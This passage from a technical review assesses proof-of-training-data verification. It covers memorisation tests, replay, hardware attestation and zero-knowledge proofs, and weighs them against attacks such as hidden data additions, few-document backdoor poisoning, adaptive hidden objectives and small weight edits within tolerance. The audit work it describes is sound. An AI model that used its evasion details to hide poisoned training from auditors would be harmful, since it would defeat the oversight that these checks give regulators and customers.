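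A lower chance of detection might still deter a Prover with a lot to lose. With one altered segment and three retrained, the Prover escapes five times out of six, so cheating has a negative expected payoff only if the penalty for getting caught is more than five times the gain from escaping. With nine altered segments, a penalty of about an eighth of the gain would be enough.

Retraining more segments also gives an honest Prover more chances to fail. Su and colleagues use the same formula to calculate this risk for their own protocol. If hardware noise pushed one honest segment in 18 over the tolerance, retraining three at random would flag an honest Prover one time in six. In PoTD the Verifier can then repeat the retraining to check whether noise caused the failure, but this takes more computing.

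The odds in the table hold only if retraining always exposes an altered segment. Choi and colleagues argue that a Prover who spreads an addition over much of the run will probably get caught, because even a few random picks should include an altered segment. But spreading a fixed amount of data makes the addition to each segment smaller. If a Prover spread 88 million hidden tokens evenly over the GPT-2 run, each segment would grow by 1 per cent. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was about 3 per cent of a segment, on a different model. Every random pick would land on an altered segment, but the Verifier might still mistake the difference for noise.

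### Skipped data and exchanged data

To simulate data subtraction, Choi and colleagues skipped 0, 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the reported examples in a segment when training GPT-2. They calculated the subtraction bound at each checkpoint from 1 per cent of the data, with 20 random seeds. The bound was close to zero for honest segments and consistently higher for segments with skipped data, even at 5 per cent. Changing the cutoff $p$ made little difference, especially for honest segments.

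The distribution of deltas shows why this worked. When training skipped half the examples, the distribution had two humps. The skipped examples, which resembled held-out data, formed the left hump, and the examples the model trained on formed the right. The bound roughly measures the share of examples in the left hump. The humps would merge in a model that memorises weakly, which fits the bound's failure on the smallest Pythia model.

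The 20 seeds are weaker support than they may appear. Choi and colleagues also report 20 seeds for the Pythia models, whose checkpoints EleutherAI had already published, so those seeds can only have changed which examples were sampled. If the same is true of GPT-2, the repetitions show that a 1 per cent sample gives stable results, but not how much the bound would vary between training runs.

The same high bound can correspond to very different amounts of skipping, or to none. Let $\lambda_0$ be the bound that the segment would have had with honest training. Under the assumptions of the derivation, the share $\kappa$ that the Prover skipped is

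$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda - \lambda_0}{1 - \lambda_0}$$

A bound of 0.5 therefore means that the Prover skipped about 47 per cent if $\lambda_0$ is 0.05, 29 per cent if it is 0.3, and nothing if it is 0.5. Retraining the segment on all the reported data shows which is true, because it gives the Verifier an honest checkpoint from which to calculate $\lambda_0$. The Verifier can also compare this checkpoint with the reported one.

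Choi and colleagues did not run this confirming step on the segments with skipped data. They infer from the result with 50 per cent more data that retraining would give visibly different weights. That is reasonable if a large share of the data was skipped. For a 5 per cent subtraction, the small Pythia addition is better evidence because retraining detected a change of about 3 per cent, though in a different model and with data added rather than skipped.

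Subtraction matters most when a Prover uses it to cover up an addition. Exchanging data this way keeps the number of training steps the same, so the spike from the extra steps disappears and the Verifier has to rely on the subtraction test. If the Prover exchanges half the segment, the subtraction bound should be about 0.5 or higher, and the Verifier would retrain the segment.

Choi and colleagues argue for this defence but do not simulate an exchange. The defence works only if the model memorises strongly enough for a tight bound and the hidden data does not teach it the missing examples anyway. They do not mention that an exchange for unfamiliar data might also remain visible to the Verifier in the weight-change plot even when the count is right, because 5 per cent of code produced a spike that the number of examples hardly explains.

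### How far the claim about known attacks holds

Choi and colleagues' experiments cover only some of the attacks in the PoL literature, although their abstract says the experiments show the toolkit catching "all known attacks". Their simulations of gluing and interpolation, two ways to falsify checkpoints, are direct evidence that a Verifier can detect simple versions of both. In PoL, a Verifier who retrains only a tiny fraction of the segments will probably miss a modest number of false ones. Fang and colleagues exploited this weakness, which the memorisation tests address by covering every segment.

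Other published attacks rely on convenient starting weights, or on artificial or reordered data that steers the model towards chosen checkpoints. Choi and colleagues left these out of their experiments because they consider the data-derived seed a sufficient defence. Later work on data forging by Suliman and colleagues and Dixit and colleagues gives that view some support, but neither group tested an attacker against the full toolkit. For these attacks, the claim about "all known attacks" therefore rests on a fairly good argument rather than an experimental result. The preprint is more careful in one place, where it limits the claim to "scalable" published attacks, but the NeurIPS version drops that word.

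Even a complete defence against PoL attacks would not be enough for PoTD, where the Prover may be willing to use a lot of compute. For example, Jia and colleagues analyse an attacker who works backwards from the final weights to a plausible starting point, and argue that this takes at least as much work as training. That would deter a thief who wants to avoid the work of training, but not a developer willing to do that much work again to conceal a dataset. PoL researchers had little reason to look for attacks that need so much compute, so their list of known attacks probably omits some that matter for PoTD.

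Choi and colleagues say that their own list is not exhaustive, and they concede several gaps:

- **Small additions.** The checks would miss a modest amount of hidden data in a few segments. Neither the weight-change plot nor the subtraction bound would single out those segments, and random retraining would probably miss them.
- **Small edits to the weights.** A Prover could alter the weights directly by an amount close to the noise. If honest re-runs differ by 0.5 units, an edit of 0.3 units in an unrelated direction raises the distance only to about 0.58, because $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.58$. A tolerance loose enough for honest Provers would probably allow this too.
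- **Combined attacks.** One form of cheating might remove the sign by which the Verifier would have noticed another. Exchanging data is the one combination for which they name a defence.
- **Misreported settings.** A Prover could make a suspiciously large weight change look normal by temporarily training with a lower learning rate than the report states. Retraining with the reported settings should reveal a large discrepancy, but only if the Verifier picks that segment. Choi and colleagues leave open whether a Prover could do this without harming the model.

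The simulated Provers did not try to adapt to the checks, except in their choice of interpolation points. The experiments therefore show more about how the tests handle careless cheating than about how they handle adaptive attacks, which other groups began to test in 2026.

| Attack | Check that exposes it | Models tested | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Weight-change plot and long-range memory check | GPT-2 | One pair of runs; no test of closely related runs |
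| Interpolation | Diagonal of the heatmap | GPT-2, Pythia 1B | Extra training might restore the diagonal |
| Addition to a few segments | Weight-change plot, then retraining | GPT-2, Pythia 70M | Small additions, and segments whose normal weight change is hard to estimate |
| Addition throughout the run | Random retraining | None | Additions too small to exceed the noise in each segment |
| Subtraction | Subtraction bound, then retraining | GPT-2, Pythia 70M, 410M and 1B | Loose bound on Pythia 70M; derivation assumes random skipping |
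| Exchange of data | Subtraction bound, then retraining | None | Weak memorisation, or hidden data close to the reported data |
| Chosen starting weights or forged data | Data-derived seed | None | Defence rests on argument |
| Small weight edits | None reliable | None | Edits within the retraining tolerance |
| Misreported settings | Retraining, if the Verifier picks the segment | None | No check directs the Verifier to the segment |

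## Tests by other research groups

Choi and colleagues concede that their checks would miss a small amount of hidden data, and most of their simulated Provers made no attempt to pass the checks. Two papers from 2026 tested the memorisation check on these weak points. Su and colleagues used an adaptive attacker, and Liu and Sharma used small quantities of undeclared text. Each paper proposes its own rival system and uses the memorisation check as a baseline, so the researchers had little incentive to get the best performance from it. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested other schemes against forged records, but it dealt with ownership disputes over small image classifiers and did not test the memorisation check.

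### How little hidden data a backdoor needs

The toolkit misses small additions, and how much this matters depends on what a Prover can achieve with them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this for backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

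250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size, while 100 were not, even though the larger models trained on proportionally more clean text. For the 13B model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

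Souly and colleagues considered an outsider who plants documents where a developer will collect them. In PoTD, the Prover knows about the documents and leaves them out of the report, but the model learns the same thing from them. If a Prover spread 420,000 hidden tokens over the 18 segments of the GPT-2 run, each segment would grow by about 0.005 per cent. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was nearly 60 times as large, at about 25 million tokens. The 420,000 tokens would be far too few to stand out in the weight-change plot, and hardware noise would probably conceal them from a Verifier who retrained a segment.

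A Prover could also leave the poisoned documents in the report and hope nobody notices them. The memorisation tests would correctly confirm that the model trained on those documents, so the Verifier would have to find them by searching the data.

The figure of 250 documents applies to simple backdoors, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour might need more data. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor in a 6.9B Pythia model. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that developers usually add. A Prover who wanted to teach a model a whole field of forbidden knowledge would probably need far more than 250 documents, and an addition of that size would be closer to what the toolkit can detect.

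### An attacker who adapts to the check

Su and colleagues designed their system, OVIG, for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the data, their order and the training settings in advance, and a committee of auditors later checks whether the provider followed them. In the attack they simulated, the provider trains on the customer's data but adds a hidden objective to the updates, so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer to a particular input.

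The attacker knows the check and can set the strength of the hidden aim from 0 (honest training) to 1. For each check, Su and colleagues searched for the greatest strength that would still pass, then measured how often the attack achieved its aim. A success rate of zero therefore means that the strongest attack that passed the check was too weak to change the answer, not that the auditors caught the attacker.

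They ran the main comparison on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it honestly for 100 steps and tested it on 10,000 examples it had not trained on. From the examples it got right, they selected the 100 where the correct token's lead over the runner-up was smallest. The attacker then restarted from the original model and tried, over 100 steps, to make the model predict the runner-up in each of those examples.

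The table shows how much the attack raised the runner-up token's logit, the raw score from which the model calculates a token's probability. Raising a token's logit by 0.69 while the other logits stay the same doubles its probability relative to that of any other token.

| Check | Greatest strength that passed (order of magnitude) | Mean rise in the runner-up's logit | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
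| None | 1 | 0.618 | 86% |
| Memorisation check | 1 | 0.290 | 86% |
| Replicated training | 0.1 | 0.010 | 64% |
| Weight-distance replay, every step | 0.0001 | 0.00013 | 0% |
| OVIG's gradient check, every step | 0.000001 | 0.0000015 | 0% |

The memorisation check roughly halved the average effect but did not prevent any additional changes of answer. For the replicated-training check, six honest servers ran the same training as the attacked one, and the auditor compared the behaviour of the resulting models. This cut the average effect by a factor of about 60, but the attack still succeeded on 64 inputs. A rise of 0.010 changes the odds by only 1 per cent, so the attack probably changed most of these answers only because they were almost tied to begin with.

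Even so, a customer could easily overlook such an attack, because it barely changed the accuracy of the models tested. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the attacker interfered with only 100 steps for each target and succeeded on all ten targets in both Qwen3-4B and ResNet-152, an image classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent, and Qwen's token accuracy rose by 0.024 percentage points.

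### What the memorisation baseline measured

The failure of the memorisation check is less surprising given that the part of the toolkit Su and colleagues used was the subtraction bound. They divided the fine-tuning into segments of ten steps and calculated the bound for each, with cutoffs at the 10th and 20th percentiles of the held-out deltas. They took the larger of the two values as the segment's score. A run passed if no segment scored above a threshold calibrated on a clean run.

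The attacker introduced the hidden aim through an extra batch of data that the auditor did not have. The subtraction bound could not reveal this because it can only detect skipped data, and the attacker had not skipped any. The memorisation test had already missed data additions in the 2023 simulations. The new experiment confirms that limit and shows that an attacker can use it to change a model's answers.

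The short segments would also have made the bound less precise. Suppose each step used 16 examples, giving 160 per segment, and honest training left 5 per cent of them below the 10 per cent cutoff. The average count would be eight examples, for a bound of 0.5, but chance would often move the count to five or 11, giving bounds of about 0.3 and 0.7. A threshold that honest runs could reliably pass would have to be above that range. With 4,800 examples from a segment, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the same variation would move the bound by only about 0.03.

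Su and colleagues say they were comparing kinds of evidence, not reproducing complete systems. Their baseline had no weight-change plot, data-order test or retraining. They also tested OVIG on cruder deviations, such as leaving out one tenth of each batch, reusing old updates or training at lower numerical precision. OVIG rejected every attacked interval and no honest ones. They did not run the memorisation check on the omitted data. Omitting data is the kind of cheating the subtraction bound is meant to detect, so the comparison gives no evidence about how well the bound detects it.

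### Whether retraining would have closed the gap

In the full PoTD protocol, the Verifier would also retrain some segments. The closest equivalent in this study is weight-distance replay, which the authors based on PoL. The auditor re-runs an interval and measures how far the resulting weights are from the reported ones. Checking Qwen at every step reduced the attack's success rate to zero. With longer intervals, the same check let through more and more of the attacks:

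| Steps between checks | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large (text classifier) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Hardware noise accumulates over longer intervals, so an auditor must allow a greater distance between the two sets of weights to avoid rejecting honest providers. An attacker can hide a deviation within that allowance. The GPT-2 segments in the 2023 experiments were 1,000 steps long, so a Verifier who retrained one might have missed a deviation this small.

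These percentages do not carry over directly to PoTD. Su and colleagues set their tolerance for honest noise by replaying training on several kinds of GPU, while a Verifier using the same kind as the Prover could set a tighter one. They also used the absolute distance between the weights, whereas segment retraining divides that distance by how far the weights moved. The results still show that retraining is a less reliable ground truth when the deviation is small and the checkpoints are far apart.

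OVIG's own check kept the success rate at 0 per cent for all three models, even with 2,000 steps between checks. The auditor re-runs the interval, then calculates the gradient of the loss on one batch twice, at the reported weights and at the re-run weights. If the two sets of weights differ by a small displacement $\delta$, the gradients differ by approximately

$$g(W + \delta) - g(W) \approx H\delta$$

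where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A displacement of 0.01 in a direction with curvature 100 changes the gradient by 1. The same displacement in a direction with curvature 0.01 changes it by only 0.0001. The auditor also compares the whole distribution of differences, at 23 percentiles, because a single total could conceal a large change in a few weights. The limits come from honest runs on ten kinds of chip, multiplied by three for safety.

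The equation also suggests that the check could miss a deviation in a direction where the loss is almost flat, because it would hardly change the gradient even if it moved the weights a long way. Su and colleagues limit their claim to "gradient-visible deviations" and exclude attacks on the optimiser's internal state, the running averages that many training methods keep between steps. Their adaptive attacker chose how strongly to pursue the hidden aim but did not look for a form of it that the gradient check would miss. The zero success rate is therefore good evidence that the check withstands this family of attacks, but a more inventive attacker might do better.

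An auditor using OVIG also replays only a sample of intervals. In the arrangement that Su and colleagues recommend, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals and the committee opens 25 of them. This adds 14.3 per cent to the computing cost. A provider who cheated in just one interval would escape 95 per cent of the time. OVIG relies on a financial deposit to make that gamble unattractive. Honest work pays better if

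$$(p - \eta)(R + L) > S + (1 - p)V$$

Here $p$ is the chance of detection, $\eta$ the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider, $R$ the fee for the job, $L$ the penalty, $S$ the money saved by cheating, and $V$ the private value of getting away with it. With $p = 0.05$, $\eta = 0.005$ and $S = 0$, deterring a provider who values a backdoor at \$10,000 would require a fee and penalty totalling more than \$211,000. A total of that size might deter a provider who wants to save on computing costs, but not one for whom the backdoor is worth millions.

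### Undeclared text in pretraining

Liu and Sharma compared the memorisation approach with their own system, Witnesses, on a task closer to PoTD. They altered a training run in three ways: replacing declared sequences with undeclared ones, adding undeclared sequences, and omitting declared ones. They spread the changes evenly over the run and varied the number of affected tokens, including amounts that earlier research, such as Souly et al., had found sufficient for poisoning.

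They plot the detection rates as curves but don't print the baseline's figures. They conclude that Witnesses detected all three kinds of change with near certainty at any amount large enough for effective poisoning, and that it outperformed the memorisation baseline. They single out addition as the change that a statistical check of this kind "cannot reliably detect". Addition is hard to detect for the same reason as in the OVIG experiment.

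The memorisation tests would also struggle to detect removals this small. Suppose a Prover left 420,000 tokens out of one GPT-2 segment, or about 410 of its 480,000 examples. A 1 per cent sample would include about four of these, and their omission would add, on average, less than half an example to the number below the 10 per cent cutoff. In an honest segment where 24 sampled examples fall below the cutoff, that number typically varies by about five by chance. If the Verifier tested the whole segment, it would still expect only about 40 extra examples among roughly 2,400, which is less than the typical chance variation of about 50.

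The difference in performance on small removals is therefore expected, because the 2023 toolkit was designed to find changes to a substantial share of the data. Liu and Sharma describe the baseline only as a statistical method, and do not specify which parts of the toolkit it included or how they set its thresholds. One can reasonably conclude from their results that memorisation scores alone cannot rule out poisoning. The results do not show how often a Verifier using the whole protocol, including retraining, would catch the same Prover.

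### A fingerprint at every training step

The main difference between Witnesses and PoTD is that Witnesses creates evidence during training. A program on the trainer's computer adds a record to a signed chain at every step:

1. It records compact fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch of data.
2. The trainer carries out the update, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
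3. The program makes a random draw that depends on these records, so the trainer cannot predict the result before committing to the step.
4. In about 1 per cent of steps, the draw triggers a replay. The program restores the earlier state, repeats the update with the declared code and data, and compares the results.

Each record must start from the state in which the previous one ended. A verifier can later check the chain without repeating the training.

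Copying all the weights at every step would take too long, so the program multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns, and stores a hash of the result as a fingerprint. Suppose one row of $\theta$ has three weights and $Q$ is the single column (0.48, 0.6, 0.64). Changing one weight always changes the fingerprint, but raising the first weight by 5 and lowering the second by 4 leaves it the same, because $0.48 \times 5 = 0.6 \times 4$. In general, if $Q$ has $l$ columns, a change to a row must affect at least $l + 1$ weights to leave the fingerprint the same. During a replay, the program also compares one randomly chosen weight. This check is more likely to expose a change that affects many weights.

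Ordinary training on hidden data changes a large share of the weights, so a replay of an affected step will almost certainly expose it. If $k$ steps include hidden data and the program replays each step with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of escape is about

$$0.99^k$$

| Steps with hidden data | Chance of escape |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

A trainer who spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps would therefore be caught about 92 per cent of the time. Putting several documents into each step would make detection less likely, but Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned examples when a large share of each batch was poisoned. They suggest that the model has to train on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps. If that is right, it limits how far a trainer can concentrate the documents.

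Replaying 1 per cent of steps is much more effective here than retraining 1 per cent of segments would be in PoTD. The program replays steps on the trainer's own hardware, where Liu and Sharma found training to be reproducible to the last bit, so one hidden document in a batch produces a clear mismatch. A PoTD Verifier who retrains 1,000 steps on another computer has to distinguish the effect of a few documents from the noise of the whole segment.

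The proven guarantee is much weaker than these odds for a deviation designed to affect very few weights. Liu and Sharma prove that such a deviation escapes one step with a probability of at most about

$$1 - p_{\text{check}}\,\frac{G}{N}$$

where $G$ is the smallest number of weights that the deviation must change to keep the fingerprint the same, and $N$ is the total number. With 100 million weights, a 1 per cent replay rate and $G = 11$, this guarantees detection only about once in a billion steps. In their experiments on models of that size, however, the fingerprint detected every structured change large enough to have a meaningful effect on the model's outputs. They also tried to alter a finished model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and the check detected all of these attempts too. This is useful evidence on small edits to the weights, which the 2023 toolkit does not cover.

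A complete chain also lets a verifier check that a text was absent from training, which memorisation tests cannot do. The program stores hashes of short runs of tokens, and the verifier looks for matches with hashes from the text. The hashes differ wherever the wording has changed, so the verifier could miss a heavily reworded copy.

### What the verifier has to trust

Liu and Sharma found that witnesses slowed the training of a model with 2 billion parameters by at most 19 per cent and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent. They used two graphics chips, and the extra work could overlap with communication between them. They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, so the overhead for the largest current models is unknown.

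The system is fast partly because the verifier trusts the program that makes the records, even though that program runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can alter the training script, data and memory but cannot forge, copy or modify this program. They protect the program by making its code very hard to read. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace this assumption but would be slower.

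To test the protection, Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to work out how the program operated and produce a false record that would pass. It failed after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full security audit, and it provides little evidence about whether a team of specialists working for a developer could succeed over several months. Anyone who broke the program could sign false records for every step, and the calculated detection rates would no longer apply.

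The verifier must also register each training run before it starts and count an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a trainer with an 8 per cent chance of escaping detection could keep restarting and would succeed after about 12 attempts on average. The verifier also needs to know that the starting weights are clean. If a trainer fine-tunes a model that already has a backdoor, the trainer can record every step honestly and the backdoor will still be there.

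A PoTD Verifier, by contrast, can run the memorisation tests on its own computers, so it does not have to trust software on the Prover's machine.

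## Cost, secrecy and fit with current training methods

A Verifier that runs memorisation tests on its own computers needs the developer's checkpoints, training data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable assets. Neither the toolkit's creators nor the groups that later tested it report that any regulator, developer or outside evaluator has used the tests on a real training run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) states that no technical means of checking developers' claims about training exists today. The closest case to a field trial is Kuditipudi and colleagues' discovery of a mislabelled Pythia model, whose checkpoints and data EleutherAI had already published.

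### What a developer would have to keep and hand over

Choi and colleagues ask for few changes to training itself. The developer only has to use the data-derived seed and store the other random seeds from the run. Choi and colleagues leave the problem of secrecy to future work.

Storage is a minor obstacle. One copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, so 100 checkpoints would fill 81 terabytes, which they consider modest for a large computing cluster. The memorisation tests need only these weights, but to retrain a segment closely, the Verifier also needs the optimiser's running averages. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a test of auditing by re-running parts of a fine-tuning job, each complete checkpoint included these averages, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the position in the data.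 Storing two 32-bit averages per weight would add 3.2 terabytes to each 405B checkpoint, bringing the total for 100 checkpoints to about 400 terabytes. If the developer discards the averages after training, the Verifier has no exact starting point for retraining.

The memorisation tests should take a smaller share of training compute as models grow. The estimate of 1.3 per cent assumes a 1 per cent sample of each segment. If Meta had divided its 15 trillion training tokens into 100 segments, a 1 per cent sample of each would contain about 180,000 examples of 8,192 tokens. But statistical precision depends on the number of examples, and 4,800 were enough for a tight subtraction bound on GPT-2. If the signal is as strong in the larger model, 5,000 examples per sample should be enough, and the tests would take about 0.04 per cent of training compute. For a \$100 million training run, that is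 about \$36,000 instead of \$1.3 million.

Retraining offers no such saving, because even one segment out of 100 costs about \$1 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that training Llama 3.1 405B took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. An auditor with 1,000 of those chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need 11 days to retrain one segment.

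The auditor's chips should also match the developer's. Deterministic operations can reduce the remaining noise, but they run somewhat more slowly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. The slowdown can be much larger when a developer splits individual layers across chips, because the available deterministic settings then cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. Su and colleagues consider bit-for-bit replay difficult to deploy in heavily optimised training.

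### Reinforcement learning

The data-derived seed also requires a dataset fixed in advance, at least one instalment at a time, which rules out reinforcement learning. In one common form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer gives the model a prompt, such as a maths problem, and the model writes several answers. A program checks each answer and assigns a reward $r_i$. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, the size and direction of the update for answer $i$ depend mainly on its advantage:

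$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the right answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The Prover cannot hash these answers in advance because they depend on weights that do not exist yet. It could record the answers and report them afterwards, but a memorisation delta would be hard to interpret because training lowers the loss on some answers and raises it on others. The record would also be weak evidence. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that an auditor who replays a reinforcement-learning log can confirm that the environment reproduces each recorded step, but not that the claimed training procedure produced the log.

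This leaves a large gap in what the toolkit can check. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of reinforcement learning as a core stage in training recent language models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think pretraining is still the largest single use of training compute, but say that leading models' abilities depend increasingly on reinforcement learning.

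Liu, Zhang and colleagues looked for a different trace that does not require a fixed text. They sampled many answers to the same prompt from the model after reinforcement learning and from the checkpoint just before it, then measured whether the success rate had changed and how far the answers had drifted. On maths problems, the two measures combined distinguished training prompts from others with an AUC of around 0.8. The AUC was about 0.7 for models that also take images, and for tasks such as using software tools.

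An AUC of 0.8 is close to the 0.82 that corresponds to a subtraction bound of 0.05 for honest pretraining. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.8 would give a bound of about 0.07 for reported prompts that the Prover really used. A Verifier might therefore adapt the subtraction test to prompts, if the developer set aside a random share of them before training. This is an inference, and the comparison is somewhat generous to the method, because the researchers reached 0.8 using labelled examples from the same kind of task as the hidden training set. With public examples instead, the AUC could still exceed 0.7, but at 0.7 the honest bound rises to 0.22.

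Easy prompts are another problem. If all eight answers to a prompt are right, none is better than the average, so the reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did find a weaker signal where the earlier model already succeeded consistently. An honest Prover could therefore appear to have skipped its easy prompts. The Verifier could measure success rates at the earlier checkpoint and leave such prompts out of the test.

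Like the memorisation tests, this method cannot find prompts that the Prover has not reported. It also needs a clear rule for marking answers, so it does not extend directly to training on people's subjective preferences. A Prover might use the reported prompts but secretly reward something else as well, and nobody has tested whether the signal would reveal that.

### Replay and secure hardware

The most direct alternative to memorisation tests is replay, also called segment retraining. In *ReplayAudit*, the trainer fine-tuned a small set of weights added to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then sealed the records. A random draw after the sealing helped determine which ten points the auditor would check. The first seven passed and the audit stopped at the eighth, after replaying 34 steps in all. The auditor's process used up to 72 gibibytes of graphics memory, so even this small job needed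 a high-end chip. This kind of fine-tuning is much easier to replay than pretraining a model across thousands of chips.

Secure hardware could in principle make replay unnecessary. With confidential computing, a chip runs a program in protected memory and signs a statement of what it is running. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that the Verifier must trust the chip's manufacturer and its handling of the encryption keys, and that current systems offer limited protection against physical tampering. These systems are also generally impractical for large-scale training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators, and worry that an international agreement would depend on a few firms' proprietary designs.

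The existing hardware might still help with secrecy, because a Verifier could run memorisation tests inside it and take out only the scores. Running these tests is a much smaller job than training, but current systems can't practically handle models with several terabytes of weights.

### Proving a loss without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a stated result without revealing its private inputs. It could solve the secrecy problem, but proving a whole training run is extremely slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that an earlier system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving as many steps as the GPT-2 run had (18,000) would take about six months, for a model a twelfth the size.

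Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by having the trainer prove only how well a finished checkpoint performs. The trainer first commits to the weights cryptographically, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then picks some texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. The auditor learns the loss but not the weights. The trainer can also prove that the loss is lower than that of another committed checkpoint.

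The memorisation tests need exactly these quantities. A Prover could commit to all its checkpoints and then prove the losses on the reported and held-out examples that the Verifier selects. Liang and colleagues mention using the loss on a single text as a membership check, but they do not apply their system to a series of training checkpoints, so it is an inference that the system could be used for PoTD. The Verifier would see the selected texts but would not need the rest of the data, because the seed can be computed from the hashes of the examples.

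Each proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The auditor can check each one in under half a second. At 50 seconds per proof, four samples of 4,800 texts would take 11 days for one segment on one chip. A developer could split this work across many chips or accept smaller samples, but the amount of computation would no longer be trivial.

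Liang and colleagues timed operations separately on artificial inputs and added up the times, so the complete system may be slower. They also prove the loss of a copy of the model whose weights are rounded to fixed-point numbers. A memorisation delta may be only a few hundredths, and nobody has checked whether the rounding obscures differences that small.

The proof also doesn't show how the trainer produced the weights. The Prover could keep its checkpoints private while the Verifier screened the segments, but the Verifier would still have to retrain the suspicious segments, which requires the weights.

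### Proving selected training steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to cover that second stage. The developer would publish a cryptographic commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During training, it would also publish fingerprints of intermediate results. Devices on the network would independently record fingerprints of the traffic between machines, which would make it harder to invent a run that never happened. The auditor would then choose training steps at random, and the developer would re-run each one and prove that the results match the earlier fingerprints.

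The proof is affordable because it covers only a random selection of the numbers in each result. If 1 per cent of them are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random picks miss every error is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

If only one number in a million is wrong, the same picks miss the error 99.5 per cent of the time. This may matter little for data addition, because training on a hidden document usually changes a large share of the weights. However, the auditor must still choose a training step in which the document appeared.

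Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a \$100 million training run, mostly to make training deterministic. A developer could also prove that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the data, without handing over the dataset. That would help a regulator who cares more about a banned category of text than the exact list of documents.

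None of this exists yet. The authors expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is the proof of backpropagation, the calculation that finds the gradient. They say nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million or more parameters. Kaizen demonstrated one for a larger model, so they presumably mean a proof of the floating-point arithmetic that chips actually perform. The design also covers only dense pretraining, which uses every weight to process every token. It leaves out reinforcement learning and the mixture-of-experts models that several leading developers now build.

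| Method | What it can establish | Cost | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests | The model probably trained on most of the reported data | 1.3% of training compute or less | Checkpoints and data; a strong enough signal |
| Replay | The declared data and code produce the recorded weights at the chosen steps | The compute for those steps, plus any slowdown from determinism | Complete saved state and comparable chips |
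| Secure hardware | A chip ran the approved program | Impractical for large-scale training at present | Trust in the manufacturer and protection from tampering |
| Proof of loss (Liang and colleagues) | A committed checkpoint has the stated loss on chosen texts | 41 to 59 seconds per text at 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Commitment before the auditor chooses the texts |
| Proof of training steps (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Chosen steps followed the committed procedure | Estimated at 2 to 10% of training cost | Deterministic dense pretraining and network monitoring |

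### The debate over what to verify first

In late 2026, much of the discussion about verifying AI agreements concerns whether to check training at all. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, where monitored computers may run permitted models but not train new ones, from training verification, where some training can continue within agreed limits, such as a cap on compute. Lui notes that AI 2040, a published plan for international agreements, would start with inference-only verification and add training verification later.

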